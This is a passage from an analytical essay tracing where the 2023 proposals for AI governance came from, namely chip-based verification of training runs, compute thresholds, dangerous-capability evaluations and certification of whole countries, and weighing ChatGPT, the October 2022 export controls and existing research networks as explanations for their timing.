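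Random sampling keeps the number of inspections manageable, but it is much better at catching large runs than small ones. Suppose a forbidden run used a share *f* of the owner's chips, and inspectors examine *k* of the owner's chips at random. If the owner has many more than *k* chips and every chip involved kept a snapshot, the chance of missing the run is about (1 − *f*) to the power *k*. With a tenth of the chips involved, 50 inspections would miss the run about 0.5 per cent of the time. With a hundredth involved, they would miss it about 60 per cent of the time, and inspectors would need to examine roughly 460 chips to bring that down to 1 per cent.

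A transcript could show how much computing power a training run used, whether the training data contained code for cyberattacks, or how much of the training relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Inspectors could also test the finished model against an agreed limit. These checks would give governments options between banning large models and ignoring them.

Shavit acknowledged gaps in the scheme. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of suitable chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments might be unable to find them. A state might tamper with chips during manufacture, a danger the 2018 report had also raised. The scheme would not cover small models, such as one that guides a terrorist's drone. It also could not stop people from copying a finished model and running it on ordinary hardware. Preventing that would mean policing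 what people do on their own computers, which he rejected on ethical grounds.

Misuse was one of his reasons for the scheme, and his main example was criminals using AI to find software flaws and spread ransomware. He also wanted rivals to be able to slow down for safety testing without fear that others would secretly race ahead. For early work on computing power, however, he credits a 2018 paper by Tim Hwang, not the report on malicious use from the same year. His comparison with nuclear inspections could have led him to the same idea without either. Brundage and Avin advised him, so the report probably had some influence, but his paper does not show what they contributed.

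### Instruments without a clear forerunner

Training-compute thresholds have the weakest link to the misuse research. The 2018 report mentioned enforceable limits on the use of hardware, but it did not suggest special rules for models whose training passed a certain number of operations.

Research on scaling made a computing threshold easier to defend. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, including Dario Amodei, showed that language models improve predictably as developers use more computing power, data and parameters. Regulators could therefore use computing power as a rough measure of a model's capability before the model existed. Anderljung and colleagues also liked their suggested threshold of 10²⁶ operations because it was simple, and because a developer that could spend about $100 million on computing could afford to comply with regulations.

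The same paper explains that a fixed threshold would become outdated because better algorithms let developers get the same performance from less computing, so dangerous models could eventually fall below it. One answer is to lower the threshold over time. If algorithms hypothetically became twice as efficient every year, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to fall to 1.25 × 10²⁵ after three years to cover models of the same ability. Someone could also take an openly available model from just below the threshold and train it further.

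Limits of this kind also appeared outside the AGI-centred texts. In a footnote, Trager and colleagues mentioned that a strict cap on training compute could help manage the risk from unprecedentedly large models, and that a carefully designed one would affect only the leading companies. Two months later, Miotti and Wasil made a cap central to *Taking control*.

The case for novelty is weaker for dangerous-capability evaluations. OpenAI's tests of GPT-2 had already influenced its decisions about what to publish, although they mostly measured whether readers believed the text. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for some more serious abilities before releasing it in March 2023. Two months later Shevlane, who had written *Structured Access*, led *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which Anderljung and colleagues cite repeatedly. They added that whether and how a developer could deploy a model should depend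 on the results, and that a regulator should be able to enforce the decision. This went further than a company testing its own product, but specialists already wanted it. In a 2023 survey that Anderljung and colleagues cite, 98 per cent of the 51 respondents agreed that AGI laboratories should run dangerous-capability evaluations.

Certifying countries was a new idea in AI, but it had precedents in international law. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, reviewed the schemes and proposals of the time and found that they certified systems, individuals and organisations. Trager and colleagues took the idea of certifying a whole jurisdiction from aviation, shipping and the rules against money laundering. Ho and colleagues had suggested a month earlier that states might refuse AI imports from uncertified countries, but Ho, Trager and Allison Carnegie worked on both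 papers, so this looks like an early outline of the same plan. Misuse research gave the group one reason to want international rules, but the certification mechanism came from scholars of international organisations.

Obscure earlier work could still turn up for any of these three proposals. It would matter most for thresholds, which have the fewest known precedents from before 2023, and least for country certification, because Trager's group openly states where that idea came from.

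### The September 2022 seminar

Ho and colleagues thank the participants who discussed early work for the paper at two seminars, in September 2022 and June 2023. The first seminar took place before the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and before ChatGPT's release that November. If the acknowledgement is accurate, neither event can have prompted the project.

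The acknowledgement gives no details of the early work, so it does not show that the group was already planning four institutions to deal with misuse. The work might have concerned rivalry between states or general questions about international bodies. The published paper also relies heavily on later material. About half of its 51 references are from 2023, including the study of AI propaganda and the article about making malware with a chatbot, though the drug-discovery experiment, one of its main examples of misuse, was already available in September 2022. The seminar is therefore good evidence that interest in international institutions preceded ChatGPT, but weak evidence of the reasons for it.

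### Why the proposals came in 2023

The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 explains the number of proposals and the attention they received better than it explains the proposals' ideas. If the two models were the main cause, the proposals should focus on general-purpose models, cite ChatGPT and GPT-4 as evidence, and date from after their release. The published texts mostly fit. Trager and colleagues point to ChatGPT's record growth and GPT-4's results on a bar exam, and the July papers deal with general-purpose systems. But the seminar took place too early to fit this explanation, and the most feared forms of misuse went well beyond what people were doing with ChatGPT.

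The chip controls of October 2022 should have had a narrower effect, drawing attention to hardware as something governments could control. There is some sign of this. Shavit argued that if the United States and China could verify how Chinese companies used advanced chips, they might avoid or reverse such bans. Ho and colleagues cited the American, Japanese and Dutch restrictions as an existing example of control over AI's inputs. But interest in hardware predated the controls by at least four years, and the controls do little to explain proposals for expert panels or shared safety research. The controls also targeted one country, whereas most of the proposals needed rivals to cooperate.

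If political demand explains the 2023 proposals, researchers should have been writing for particular meetings and decisions. Trager and colleagues come close to saying they were. Their introduction lists a White House meeting with company heads, a US Senate hearing, statements by Guterres and the BRICS countries, and plans for a British summit, all from May to July 2023. They observe that even people calling for international governance had only "nascent ideas" about what would work, and they recommend using a summit to agree on the next steps. Researchers have an interest in presenting their work as timely, but the dates support their account. This explanation is largely compatible with one based on ChatGPT, since the new models probably created much of the demand. But it doesn't explain Shavit's paper, which was published in March, before any of those events. Shavit wrote that researchers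 should have technical methods ready in case the political will appeared later.

The remaining possibility is that an existing network of researchers finally had an audience. The familiar names, the older instruments and the drafts begun before the public became interested are all consistent with this. The network explanation accounts less well for thresholds, country certification and the involvement of 35 people who wrote the three main papers but had not signed the 2018 report. Probably, some researchers already had ideas about access, testing and computing power, specialists in international relations had institutional models to offer, and ChatGPT then gave politicians a reason to ask for both at once.

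Earlier drafts could still change this account. If the September 2022 version of the paper on institutions already cited chemical weapons and cyberattacks as reasons to act, the case for continuity with misuse research would be much stronger. If it covered only competition between states, misuse probably entered the paper during the following ten months, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were in the news.
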